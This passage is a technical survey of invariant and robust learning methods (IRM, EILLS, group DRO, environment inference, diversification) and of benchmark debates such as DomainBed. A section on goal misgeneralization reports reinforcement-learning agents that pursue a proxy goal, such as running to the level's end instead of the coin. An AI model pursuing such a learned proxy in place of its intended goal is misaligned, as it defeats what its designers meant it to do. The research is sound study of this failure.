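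*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* gives an example in which EILLS and ICP produce different results. X₁ and X₂ cause Y, X₃ is an effect of Y whose strength differs between two environments, and X₄ is irrelevant. Y has the same distribution in both environments, so the empty set passes ICP's test and ICP returns no causes. EILLS also minimizes error, so with a large enough γ it selects X₁ and X₂.

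Fan and colleagues prove that EILLS finds the true weights, for large enough γ, under a condition close to the weakest possible. The condition is that for any set of inputs that includes a variable correlated with the noise in Y, the best linear weights differ between at least two environments. An unvaried correlate violates it. In case 2, the best weights on X₁ and X₂ are ½ and ½ in both environments, so EILLS selects (X₁ + X₂)/2, as IRM does.

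The condition can also fail by coincidence. In another example from the 2025 paper, X₁ causes Y with a coefficient of 1, and the effect X₂ equals ½Y plus noise in one environment and 2Y plus noise in the other. The best weight on X₂ alone is 0.4 in both environments. The rule that uses this weight has exactly the same total error as the causal rule, so the data provide no basis for choosing between them. A third environment with any other multiplier would distinguish them.

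When the condition holds, EILLS uses samples to learn the causal weights as efficiently as ordinary regression uses them to learn associations. But it requires a lot of computation, because finding the minimum means searching through sets of inputs. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (Gu and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach from linear rules to neural networks. It replaced the yes-or-no choice about each input with a random switch that gradient descent can adjust. This works well in practice, but training is not guaranteed to reach the right set.

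The 2025 paper explains why a guarantee is hard to get: its NP-hardness result holds even for problems where every wrong set of inputs gives clearly different predictions in the two environments. Greater diversity makes the right set easier to recognise without making it easier to find in the worst case. Sparse regression also searches for a small set of inputs, but it has an efficient approximation that predicts reasonably well. If P ≠ NP, no efficient method can guarantee even reasonably good predictions for the invariance problem.

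As a compromise, the paper therefore adds to ordinary least squares a penalty on the size of each weight, which is heavier for inputs that make predictions vary more between environments. One setting limits the size of the input sets examined, and so the computation time. The other, γ, moves the solution smoothly from the ERM rule at zero to the causal rule at large values, provided that the causal rule is identifiable within the computation limit.

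An intermediate γ can be sensible. If 95% of cows stand on grass in one country and 70% in another, an invariant predictor ignores the grass altogether. This is right for a country where no cows stand on grass, but it wastes information wherever more than half of them do. The best γ depends on where the predictor will be used, and the user has to choose it.

In *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions*, Kim, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add an invariance penalty to generative models that simulate what would happen under a different treatment. They assume that some features have the same relation to the outcome in every environment, so the faithfulness assumption matters as much there as in IRM.

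The table compares the methods in their exact forms, with unlimited data. "ERM's rule" means the rule that minimises the pooled training error.

| Method | What it holds constant across environments | What must vary to remove a spurious feature | When it gives ERM's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | Average label for given features | The best classifier on any representation that uses the feature | ERM's rule is optimal in every environment |
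| REx | Risk | The risk of any rule that uses the feature and has lower total risk | ERM's rule has equal risk everywhere |
| IRM with bottleneck | As IRM, with the least information | As IRM, or nothing if the feature is redundant | Both penalties are switched off |
| MRI-v1 | Average product of prediction and label | The feature's average product with the label | ERM's rule already meets the constraint |
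| ISR-Mean | Average features within a class | Class averages, in every spurious direction | The user keeps every direction |
| ISR-Cov | Covariance of features within a class | Class variance, in every spurious direction | The user keeps every direction |
| EILLS | Best weights on the chosen inputs | Best weights for every set that includes the feature | ERM's weights are best in every environment |
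| Weighted penalty (2025) | Nothing exactly; it penalises variation | Predictions, when the rule includes the feature | γ is zero, or no predictions vary |

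## What to do when the spurious feature never varies

When a suspected feature has the same relation to the label in every training environment, comparing environments can't settle whether to trust it. The other ways to settle it depend on whether the relation has exceptions. Case 1 had exceptions, because colour disagreed with the label in 10% of the images in both environments. If colour had matched the label in every image, nothing in the data would have distinguished the two.

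A cross-table of the label against the suspected feature shows whether the sample contains any exceptions to the correlation. If the cells where exceptions would appear are empty, the correlation is perfect in the sample but may not be in the population it came from. With no exceptions in 1,000 examples, the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as about 0.3%, and a larger sample might include a few.

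### Making colour uninformative

If the data contain exceptions to a correlation, we can change the correlation by reweighting the data instead of collecting more. In case 1, we can give each image whose colour matches its label a weight of 0.5/0.9 (about 0.56) and every other image a weight of 0.5/0.1 (5). Both groups then have the same total weight, so colour matches the label half the time and is useless for predicting it. The digit's errors are independent of the colour's, so the digit still matches the label 75% of the time. Ordinary training on the weighted data therefore returns the digit rule, which is right 75% of the time in the target environment, compared with 10% for IRM's rule.

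Weighting the examples adds noise because a few images now count for a great deal. A standard measure of the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For n examples and a colour flip rate β, this is 4β(1 − β)n.

| Colour flip rate | Weight if colour matches | Weight if it does not | 1,000 examples count as about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.56 | 5 | 360 |
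| 1% | 0.51 | 50 | 40 |
| 0% | no solution | no solution | – |

At a flip rate of zero, there is nothing to give the larger weight to.

The data do not determine which feature to neutralise. Weighting examples by 0.67 when the digit matches the label and by 2 when it does not would make the digit uninformative, and the trained model would use the colour rule. Reweighting replaces the faithfulness assumption with the assumption that someone has correctly identified every spurious feature.

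### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) uses the same knowledge without fixing the weights in advance. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training data into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious attribute, and minimise the largest average loss of any group:

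minimise max E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | group g] over f, with g ranging over all groups.

This is worst-case training over groups instead of environments, which changes the result in case 1. The two environments are identical, so the loss in the worst one equals the average loss, and minimizing it gives ERM's rule. The four groups differ, but the digit rule has a loss of 0.375 in each of them. No rule can do better in its worst group, because a rule's worst-group loss is at least its average loss over the equally weighted groups. That average is the loss on the reweighted data from above, which can't be lower than 0.375.

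Group DRO on its own achieved little in large networks. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent on test data. "Standard" means training until the network fits the data, with the usual regularisation, and "early" means stopping after a few passes.

| Data set | Smallest group | ERM, standard | Group DRO, standard | ERM, early | Group DRO, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
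| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI (text) | 1,521 of 206,175 | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so it already minimises the group DRO objective, even if it has only memorised the 56 waterbirds on land. The same is true of reweighting, since a loss of zero stays zero under any weights. When early stopping prevents a perfect fit, ERM does poorly on the small groups. Group DRO avoids this, but its average accuracy is one to three points lower. A weight penalty thousands of times stronger than the default had a similar effect to early stopping on the two image data sets, but not on the text.

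Group DRO still generalises less well on small groups. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, its accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also tried adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a setting to tune, so that training gives more weight to groups that are likely to generalise badly.

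### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise the bird. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained ordinary networks on versions of Waterbirds and tested them on normal images and on birds against a plain grey background. When 95% of the training backgrounds matched the bird, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on normal images and 93.7% on grey ones. When all of them matched, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. The networks had learned the features that describe the bird, but their final layers gave too much weight to background features.

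Deep feature reweighting keeps the trained network and replaces only its last layer. It fits the new layer by logistic regression on a small held-out set in which every group is equally common. This requires far fewer examples that break the spurious correlation than training a whole network does, but it still requires some. If the correlation is perfect in the training data, those examples have to come from elsewhere.

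The method also depends on the network having already learned the features to be reweighted. The Waterbirds networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they could probably already recognise many features of birds. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks without this pretraining, using images that joined a simple handwritten digit, the spurious feature, to a harder picture. When the digit correlated perfectly with the label, they could still recover the harder feature well if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical data and found that it can improve performance on the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious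 correlations.

### Guessing the environments

Often nobody has labelled the spurious feature, but an algorithm can try to find the groups. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) first trains an ordinary model, which is expected to rely on the spurious feature. It then uses that model to divide the data into environments that differ as much as possible, and trains an invariant predictor on them.

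In case 1, this could work well. Suppose the first model predicts from colour, and we put the images it gets right in one environment and the ones it gets wrong in a second. Colour then always matches the label in the first environment and never in the second, while the digit predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in both. IRM would therefore discard colour. But if the first model relied on the digit, the same procedure would make the digit look unstable, and IRM would keep colour.

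Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that this is a limit of the data and not of one algorithm. Their example pools two equally large environments with binary features X₁ and X₂. In the pooled data, both features match the label 63.75% of the time, only X₁ does 11.25% of the time, only X₂ does 21.25% of the time, and neither does in the remaining 3.75%. Two different processes produce exactly these figures:

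- X₁ is always right 75% of the time, while X₂ is right 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
- X₂ is always right 85% of the time, while X₁ is right 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

The stable feature is X₁ in one process and X₂ in the other, so no method that uses only pooled inputs and labels can identify it correctly in both. They prove more generally that any such pooled distribution has an alternative explanation with different invariant features.

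They turned the example into two image data sets. The digit's shape is stable in Colored MNIST, while in MCOLOR colour is stable and shape is spurious. The figures are test accuracy in percent.

| Method | Colored MNIST | MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL, with inferred environments | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM, with the true environments | 66.4 | 84.7 |

On Colored MNIST alone, EIIL seems to do without environment labels what IRM needs them to do. MCOLOR shows that EIIL relies on a built-in assumption about which feature is spurious, and that this assumption happens to hold on Colored MNIST.

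Lin and colleagues propose ZIN, a method that infers environments from an extra variable Z that comes with each example, such as its date or location. ZIN learns a function that assigns examples to K environments according to Z. For each inferred environment, it fits a separate classifier on the current representation and measures how much this lowers the loss compared with the shared classifier. ZIN trains the assignment to maximize the total improvement and the representation to minimize it. This penalizes a representation that relies on a spurious feature, using whichever division of Z makes that feature look least stable.

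This can help when the recorded environments are uninformative. If ten hospitals use the same scanner and its software changed halfway through data collection, splitting the images by date could reveal an artefact that comparing the hospitals cannot. Instead of faithfulness, ZIN assumes that the spurious relation changes with Z and the relation worth keeping does not. If the artefact is equally common at every date, ZIN has no advantage over IRM.

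### Moving the coin

When the spurious feature and the label are perfectly correlated, these methods have no counterexamples to learn from, so the missing information has to come from outside the training set. The most direct source is a new environment in which the suspected mechanism differs, preferably because someone changed it deliberately.

The best-known demonstration comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they placed it at random, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. It was still skilled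 at the game, but it had learned to move right instead of to get the coin.

A program generated the training levels, so they differed in layout, obstacles and enemies. This variety taught the agent to play but gave it no information about the coin, just as a hundred different variances of X₁ give no information about X₂ in case 2. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often in the test, and increasing that share reduced the misses further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, reports a replication in which agents learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level.

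Ordinary training made good use of so few exceptions without any invariance penalty, probably because the coin determines the reward completely, so an agent that goes for the coin loses nothing in the other 98% of levels. In case 1, by contrast, the digit predicts the label imperfectly. If colour mispredicted the label in 2% of images, ERM would still follow colour, because colour would still predict the label better than the digit does.

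Small variations are not always enough, either. In a maze game from the same study, the agent had to reach a piece of cheese that lay in the upper right corner during training. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in a gradually larger region around the corner. The agent got better at mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

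When no training example separates the spurious feature from the intended one, the outcome depends on which is easier for the learner to pick up. In another maze, the target in training was always a yellow line. When the team then offered a yellow gem and a red line, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time. The training data are consistent with both choices. Even two parts of the same agent can learn different features. In CoinRun, the part that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions next to the end wall. When the team made that wall permeable, the part that chooses actions moved the agent straight through it in all 114 trials that reached the wall.

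An intervention replaces faithfulness with a much weaker assumption, that the experimenter changed the suspected feature without changing the relation the model should learn. But someone must first suspect the feature, for example by noticing that a coin is always in the same place.

### Editing the background

If nobody can photograph cows on beaches, software can put beach backgrounds into existing photographs of cows. In case 1, adding a colour-swapped copy of every image would make colour independent of the label. Unlike reweighting, this works even when the flip rate is zero, and it uses all the original digits.

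Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, do this for photographs in three steps:

1. One model finds the object in the image and another traces its outline. An image generator then repaints everything outside the outline from a prompt such as "lake" or "forest", giving four new versions of each training image.
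2. The network learns to give similar representations to versions that show the same object against different backgrounds, and different representations to other images.
3. The network learns the labels, first with equal weight on every group and then with group DRO.

Worst-group accuracy, in percent, compares as follows with methods described above:

| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
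| ERM | 70.8 | 61.3 | 74.9 |
| Group DRO | 91.6 | 67.1 | 76.1 |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.3 | 72.8 | 87.3 |
| Generated backgrounds | 92.5 | 81.7 | 87.4 |

The gain over last-layer retraining is clear only on MetaShift. On the other two data sets it is 0.2 and 0.1 points, well within the variation between runs. Leaving out the comparison of versions in step 2 lowered accuracy on Waterbirds from 92.5% to 89.6%. These benchmarks contain some real exceptions to the spurious correlation, which last-layer retraining and group DRO can use. A benchmark with a perfect correlation would be a fairer test of what generated images add, because the other methods would have no exceptions to use.

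Every edited image keeps its old label, so the method replaces faithfulness with the assumption that the old label is still correct. This is safe for birds, because changing the background doesn't change the species. It is not safe in case 2, where replacing X₂ with random values while keeping Y would teach a model to ignore X₂. That is right if X₂ is an effect of Y, but wrong if it is a cause. The editing software must also separate the object from its surroundings. It can't remove a cue inside the object's outline, such as light reflected from water onto a bird's feathers, and poor repainting may add new cues.

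### Several predictors and one choice

Another option is to learn several rules that fit the training data. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) train a network with several outputs, called heads, each of which must predict the training labels correctly. Their method, DivDis, also penalises the heads for giving statistically related answers on unlabelled examples from the target environment. If all the training cows stand on grass, one head may learn to classify images by the animal and another by the landscape. These heads agree on every training image but disagree on a cow in the desert.

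A person then chooses between the heads. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling the examples on which the heads disagree most, or looking at maps of the image regions each head relies on. In the test with digits joined to photographs of cars and trucks, one label was enough to pick the better head.

"Diversify and Disambiguate" tests its method, DivDis, on versions of standard benchmarks with every exception to the spurious correlation removed. On Waterbirds, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy in the worst group. Choosing the better of two independently trained networks gave only 36.0%, because both had learned the background. With four labelled target examples, DivDis also did better than last-layer retraining did with 128.

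In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) developed a similar method, D-BAT, which trains the predictors one after another. The first is an ordinary model. The second must also fit the training labels, but give the opposite answer to the first on unlabelled examples. To justify the method, Pagliardini and colleagues explicitly assume that some predictor is optimal in both the training and target environments.

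The two penalties suit different unlabelled data. If the landscape matches the animal half the time, predictions from the two are statistically independent, which is the best case for DivDis. If the landscape never matches, the predictions are always opposite, which is the best case for D-BAT. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) confirmed this pattern in experiments, with accuracy falling by up to 30 points away from each method's best case. If the landscape always matches in the unlabelled data as well, both methods drop to chance. The unlabelled data, in effect a new environment without labels, therefore have to break the correlation.

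Disagreement alone also does not lead to features that a person would recognise, because two heads could disagree about many irrelevant details. Benoit and colleagues found that replacing the best combination of network design and pretraining with the second best could lower accuracy by 20 points, and that training more than two predictors did not meaningfully help. This approach therefore replaces faithfulness with the assumptions that the unlabelled data separate the features, that the network tends to make the heads disagree about the right features, and that the person recognises the right predictor.

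*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to the coin game, using a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI. The agent trained with the coin at the end of the level, then explored, without reward, 50 levels with the coin elsewhere. The algorithm produced two candidate goals, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the end. It showed a person a typical image for each, and the person picked the coin. After further training on that goal, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of new levels, compared with 65.4% for an agent that pursued the average of both goals with no human choice, 59.1% for an ordinary agent, and 55.5% for a program that just kept moving right.

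A single yes-or-no answer was thus worth about six points more than hedging. The result covers one game, and other researchers can't examine the algorithm, but it fits the general pattern that the hard part is producing the alternatives, and choosing between them then takes little effort.

### A preference built into the training

A method needs neither new data nor human input if it has a rule for choosing between features that are equally stable in training. *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) addresses what it calls "spurious invariant features", which are stable in all the training environments but change in a new one. Its method adds a penalty on H(Φ|Y), the entropy of the features given the label, to the IRM objective. The penalty is small when the features of each class form a tight cluster.

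The proof assumes that the learned feature is a mixture, Φ = aZ + bS, of a truly invariant feature Z and a spurious one S. The squares of a and b sum to 1, and Z and S are independent given the label. A known inequality then gives

H(Φ|Y) ≥ a²H(Z|Y) + b²H(S|Y).

If S has the higher conditional entropy, the right-hand side is smallest when b is zero. Minimising the entropy while keeping the IRM loss within a suitable limit therefore removes the spurious feature, even if it never varied.

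The penalty works only if invariant features cluster more tightly than spurious ones. Case 1 violates this condition. Given the label, the digit is wrong 25% of the time and has 0.81 bits of entropy, while colour is wrong 10% of the time and has 0.47 bits, so the penalty would favour colour.

The experiments match this analysis. On a version of Colored MNIST in which the label is the digit itself, the method reached 85.7% accuracy, about 14 points more than IRM with a bottleneck. On the original version, which has noisy labels, it reached 17.5%, about the same as ERM. On two artificial data sets with three environments, every method scored about 52% or less. With six environments, the method scored 84% and 90%, and IRM scored 86% on both. These differences are meaningless because the standard deviations were 17 to 19 points.

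Preferring tight clusters relies on an assumption about the data, just as preferring stable relations does. The assumption may be reasonable for photographs, where backgrounds often vary more than animals, but unreasonable for X-rays, where a hospital's metal marker always looks the same while the appearance of a disease varies.

### Extrapolating from nothing

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* takes from risk extrapolation the idea of exaggerating the differences between training environments, and applies it to the IRMv1 penalty. It replaces the squared average derivative in each environment with the average squared derivative,

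Jᵉ = E[(∂ℓ(w·Φ(Xᵉ), Yᵉ)/∂w)²] at w = 1,

and then penalises the combination

(1 − αm) · max Jᵉ + α · Σ Jᵉ,

where m is the number of environments and α may be negative. A second version penalises the sum of the Jᵉ plus their variance.

This helps when the environments differ a little. In a regression experiment with two environments, the error in the causal weights was 55% lower than with IRMv1 when the noise scales were 0.2 and 2, 72% lower at 0.2 and 1, and 29% lower at 0.2 and 0.6. Both methods did worst with the most similar pair of environments.

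If the environments are identical, all the Jᵉ equal a single value J, so the combination above reduces to J for any α, and the variance is zero. The objective is then an average over examples of the loss plus a multiple of its squared derivative, which is ERM with an unusual loss function. In case 1, the resulting predictions have the sign of the colour bit for every λ, so they are right 10% of the time in the target environment, as before.

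Environments that differ in the wrong respect can make matters worse. In case 2, with half the squared error as the loss, the rule (X₁ + X₂)/2 has J values of 0.75 and 2.25 in the two environments, while X₁ alone has 1 and 4. The rule that uses X₂ has lower values and a smaller difference between them, so it does better under either version of the penalty. Extrapolation still assumes a weaker form of faithfulness, in which the target environments may differ more than the training ones did, but only in the same directions.

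### Declining to answer

Even when there is no way to tell which predictor is right, a system can detect where the predictors disagree. Pagliardini and colleagues average their predictors' outputs, so the combined prediction gives the conflicting answers roughly equal probability. The system could pass those cases to a person. If one of the predictors is right everywhere, any answer they all agree on is also right.

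Case 1 shows that this condition is stricter than it looks. The digit rule is right only 75% of the time. The digit and colour rules agree on 70% of the training images, and 96% of those shared answers are correct. In the target environment, they agree on 30% of images, and only 25% of the shared answers are correct. Colour is usually wrong there, so when the digit rule agrees with it, both are probably wrong. The rise in disagreement from 30% to 70% is the more useful warning, and one can measure it without labels.

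### Limiting the damage

ICP handles the uncertainty about X₂ in case 2 by leaving X₂ out of its report. A prediction rule must give X₂ some weight, even if that weight is zero, but it can hedge by using an intermediate weight. Suppose we know that X₂ is either an effect of Y or a cause of it, as in the two systems that produced identical data, and that it may shift by 10 in either direction. The rule (X₁ + X₂)/2 can then have an error as high as 25.5, and X₁ alone can have an error as high as 26. The rule 0.75X₁ + 0.25X₂ has a worst-case error of about 6.9 in both systems. Another rule always does better in any given case, but no linear rule has a lower worst-case error across the two systems.

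Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, develop a general theory of such compromises for linear models. The label is a fixed weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, which may be correlated with the inputs because of hidden influences. Environments shift the inputs. The training data reveal the true weights only along the directions in which the training environments moved the inputs, so many sets of weights remain possible. A rule's worst-case robust risk is its largest error over all of these sets and over all shifts up to a given size. For a rule with weights β, it is

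γ′(C + ‖Uᵀβ‖)² + γ(β_S − β)ᵀM(β_S − β) + R⁰(β).

The last term is the rule's error in an unshifted reference environment. The middle term is the damage from shifts in familiar directions, which depends on β_S, the identified part of the true weights, and on the shape M and size γ of those shifts. The first term is the damage from shifts in new directions. γ′ is the size of these new shifts, ‖Uᵀβ‖ measures how strongly the rule responds to them, and C is an upper limit on the size of the part of the true weights that the data do not identify.

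Even a rule that does not respond to the new directions incurs a risk of γ′C². No algorithm can avoid this risk, because it comes from what the data leave undetermined. When the new shifts are large enough, the best rule has zero response to them, which Kostin and colleagues describe as abstaining in those directions. When the shifts are small, some response is worth the risk. Ordinary regression and anchor regression, a method that protects against larger versions of the training shifts, both keep a response however large the new shifts are, so their worst-case risk grows faster than it needs to.

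The team tested this on measurements of gene activity in single cells. They predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. They trained on undisturbed cells and cells in which one of the three predictor genes was disabled. When the same gene was disabled in the test cells, anchor regression and a related method did best. When some test cells had a different gene disabled, the hedged rule did better, and its advantage grew with the share of such cells.

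The limit C has to come from outside the data, and the result depends on it more than it seems to. In case 2, the training environments move X₁ and X₂ together, so the unseen direction is the one in which they move apart. A rule that ignores this direction gives both inputs the same weight, which yields (X₁ + X₂)/2, the rule IRM had already produced. A limit on the overall size of the true weights does not distinguish between Y not responding to X₂ at all and Y responding to X₂ alone, and equal weights lie halfway between these possibilities. The compromise of 0.25 was better only because we had ruled out any response above one half, which required knowing something about how X₂ comes about.

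## Choosing a model and judging a claim of robustness

Every training method requires choosing settings, such as λ, the learning rate and when to stop training. Researchers usually train with many settings and keep the model that does best on validation data, which are examples set aside from the training sources. This works when later data resemble the validation data, but that assumption may not hold for a predictor meant for new environments.

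### Why validation data reward the spurious feature

In the training environments of Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label correctly on 85% of images on average, and digit shape on 75%. A network that relies on colour therefore scores higher on validation images from those environments, and a larger validation set only makes it more certain to be chosen. A lower λ lets the network use more colour, so choosing λ by validation accuracy tends to turn IRM back into ERM.

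Setting aside a whole environment doesn't help here either. Only one environment would remain for training, and IRM's constraint does nothing in a single environment, because the ERM rule is already optimal there. A rule that follows colour would also have the best accuracy in the environment set aside. This procedure can detect reliance on colour only if colour already misleads in one of the training environments.

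A small invariance penalty does not prove that a model is good, since a predictor that ignores its input has a penalty of zero. Invariance in training may also not extend to new environments. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, 2022) found that many algorithms learned representations that were invariant across the training environments but not in unseen ones.

Tuning on the test environment avoids these problems by using information that nobody would have in practice. According to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Arjovsky and colleagues chose the original IRM settings this way. They tried random settings and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments, but they chose ERM's settings arbitrarily. Part of IRM's lead of almost 50 points over ERM on Colored MNIST may therefore come from this difference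 in tuning.

To test whether selection explained IRMv1's whole lead over ERM, the later paper ran each method 100 times with random settings from the same ranges, using squared error. IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss, so selection doesn't explain the whole lead. The search had produced good networks, but they could not be identified from the training data, since the run that best minimised the IRMv1 objective on the training environments had a notably higher test loss than a rule that always predicts zero.

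Worst-group accuracy is a better criterion if somebody can name the suspected feature. A rule that follows colour misclassifies every image whose colour disagrees with its label, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%, while the digit rule gets about 75% in every group. This criterion works even in case 1, because 10% of the images there are exceptions to the colour rule. But it requires knowing that colour is the problem, and IRM was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

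### DomainBed: a tuned ERM was hard to beat

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's four inventors, ran the best-known comparison in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They built DomainBed, a shared test for methods that learn from several environments. It covered nine algorithms and seven image data sets, including Colored MNIST, the camera-trap photographs, and collections that mix photographs with drawings. Each environment served in turn as the test environment, with the others used for training.

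Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings of each algorithm for each test environment. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all, and compared three ways of choosing among the 20 settings. The table gives the average test accuracy in percent.

| Validation data | ERM, all data sets | IRM, all data sets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
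| From the training environments | 67.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training environment held out in turn | 63.8 | 62.9 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| From the test environment | 68.9 | 69.2 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" found that no algorithm it tested beat ERM's average by more than one point, however the settings were chosen. ERM also beat all previously published results on the four data sets checked. The paper suggests that this may be due to a larger network, careful tuning, strong data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and, on one data set, more training data.

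The Colored MNIST figures are averages over three test environments, in which colour matches the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. When the 10% environment is among the training data, colour matches the label on about half the pooled images, so it is little help in predicting the label and ERM can reach 75%. When the 10% environment is the test environment, a network that follows colour gets 10%. The average of 75, 75 and 10 is about 53, close to ERM's 52.0. IRM's 51.8 suggests that it also failed on the 10% environment. IRM reached 70.2 with validation data from the test environment, so the search had again produced good networks that could not be identified from the training environments.

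IRM's small overall lead in the last row comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six data sets it trailed ERM by 1.8 points on average, even with settings tuned on the test environment.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. Any such rule relies on an assumption about the target environments. Researchers who use validation data from the training environments assume that later data will be similar, and those who hold out environments assume that new ones come from the same population. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call these assumptions untestable.

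Their networks are old, and *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticises the protocol for not dealing explicitly with pretrained weights. A network pretrained on a huge collection of images may already have learned about the environment that is supposed to be unseen. But the finding has held up fairly well. In 2026, *DeconDTN-Toolkit* still found that gains over ERM from methods like IRM were small and varied from one data set to another. Researchers now argue about what such results mean.

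### Do the benchmarks contain a harmful shift?

A model that relies on a shortcut can still do better than one that ignores it, even in a test environment that differs from the training environments, because the shortcut may be weaker there but still predict the label better than the invariant feature does. In Colored MNIST, ignoring colour improves test accuracy only when colour's accuracy falls below the digit's 75%.

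Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many popular benchmarks contain no shift of this harmful kind. Their evidence is accuracy on the line, a pattern in which models with higher accuracy on the training distribution tend to have higher accuracy in the test environment. They derive conditions under which a test can reliably measure reliance on spurious features, and show that this pattern should not be strong under those conditions. It is strong in most of the leading benchmarks. An earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states more concretely that the test environment should reverse the non-causal correlation or make it much weaker relative to the noise.

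On this view, ERM's success is an artifact of misspecified data sets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's description of DomainBed supports this. They write that in every data set except Colored MNIST, the environment changes the images but probably gives no information about how images relate to labels. An invariance penalty therefore has little to remove in such data.

Even Colored MNIST stops being a hard test if the training data include an environment where the correlation between colour and label is reversed. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth environment to the usual three. The gap between the standard methods' worst-case and median accuracy remained large when the new environment had the usual correlation, but was much smaller when the correlation was reversed.

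Averages can also hide a harmful shift. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the test sets of widely used benchmarks and found groups of similar examples, sometimes more than half of the test set, on which models that were more accurate in training were less accurate. Such a search will tend to find some groups by chance, so the result is convincing only to the extent that the groups make sense and this reversal also holds for models not used in the search.

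These arguments explain why DomainBed can't show that IRM is useless, but they give no evidence that it helps. If we keep only the benchmarks in which a shortcut reverses, we learn how well methods handle reversals but not how often reversals happen. Accuracy on the line is also an imperfect diagnostic. If all the models compared rely on colour equally and differ only in how well they recognise digits, those that recognise digits better will be more accurate in every environment. Their accuracies will then fall on a line even though relying on colour does great harm.

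### Are causal relations stable in real data?

The other dispute concerns the premise that a label's relation to its causes stays the same. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this premise on 16 prediction tasks, each with natural environments, using tabular data on health, employment, education, benefits and politics. They sorted the features themselves, with help from published research, rather than using an algorithm.

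In the diabetes prediction task, for example, the environments were racial groups. The causal features included education and past smoking. A wider set of "arguably causal" features added obesity and diet, which may be effects of the diagnosis as well as causes. High blood pressure counted as an effect. Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model on each set of features, with 50 settings per method, and chose among them by accuracy on validation data from the training environments.

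In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the highest accuracy in both the training and the new environments, within statistical error. The drop in accuracy from training to new environments was no smaller for models that used only the causal features, except in one task where those models simply predicted the more common label. In all five tasks with known effects of the label, adding those effects to the causal features improved accuracy in new environments. This is the opposite of what happens in the three-variable example when X₂ shifts.

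In the eight of Nastl and Hardt's tasks that had enough training environments, neither IRM nor REx improved on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. They also ran ICP on six tasks, and it returned a cause in only one.

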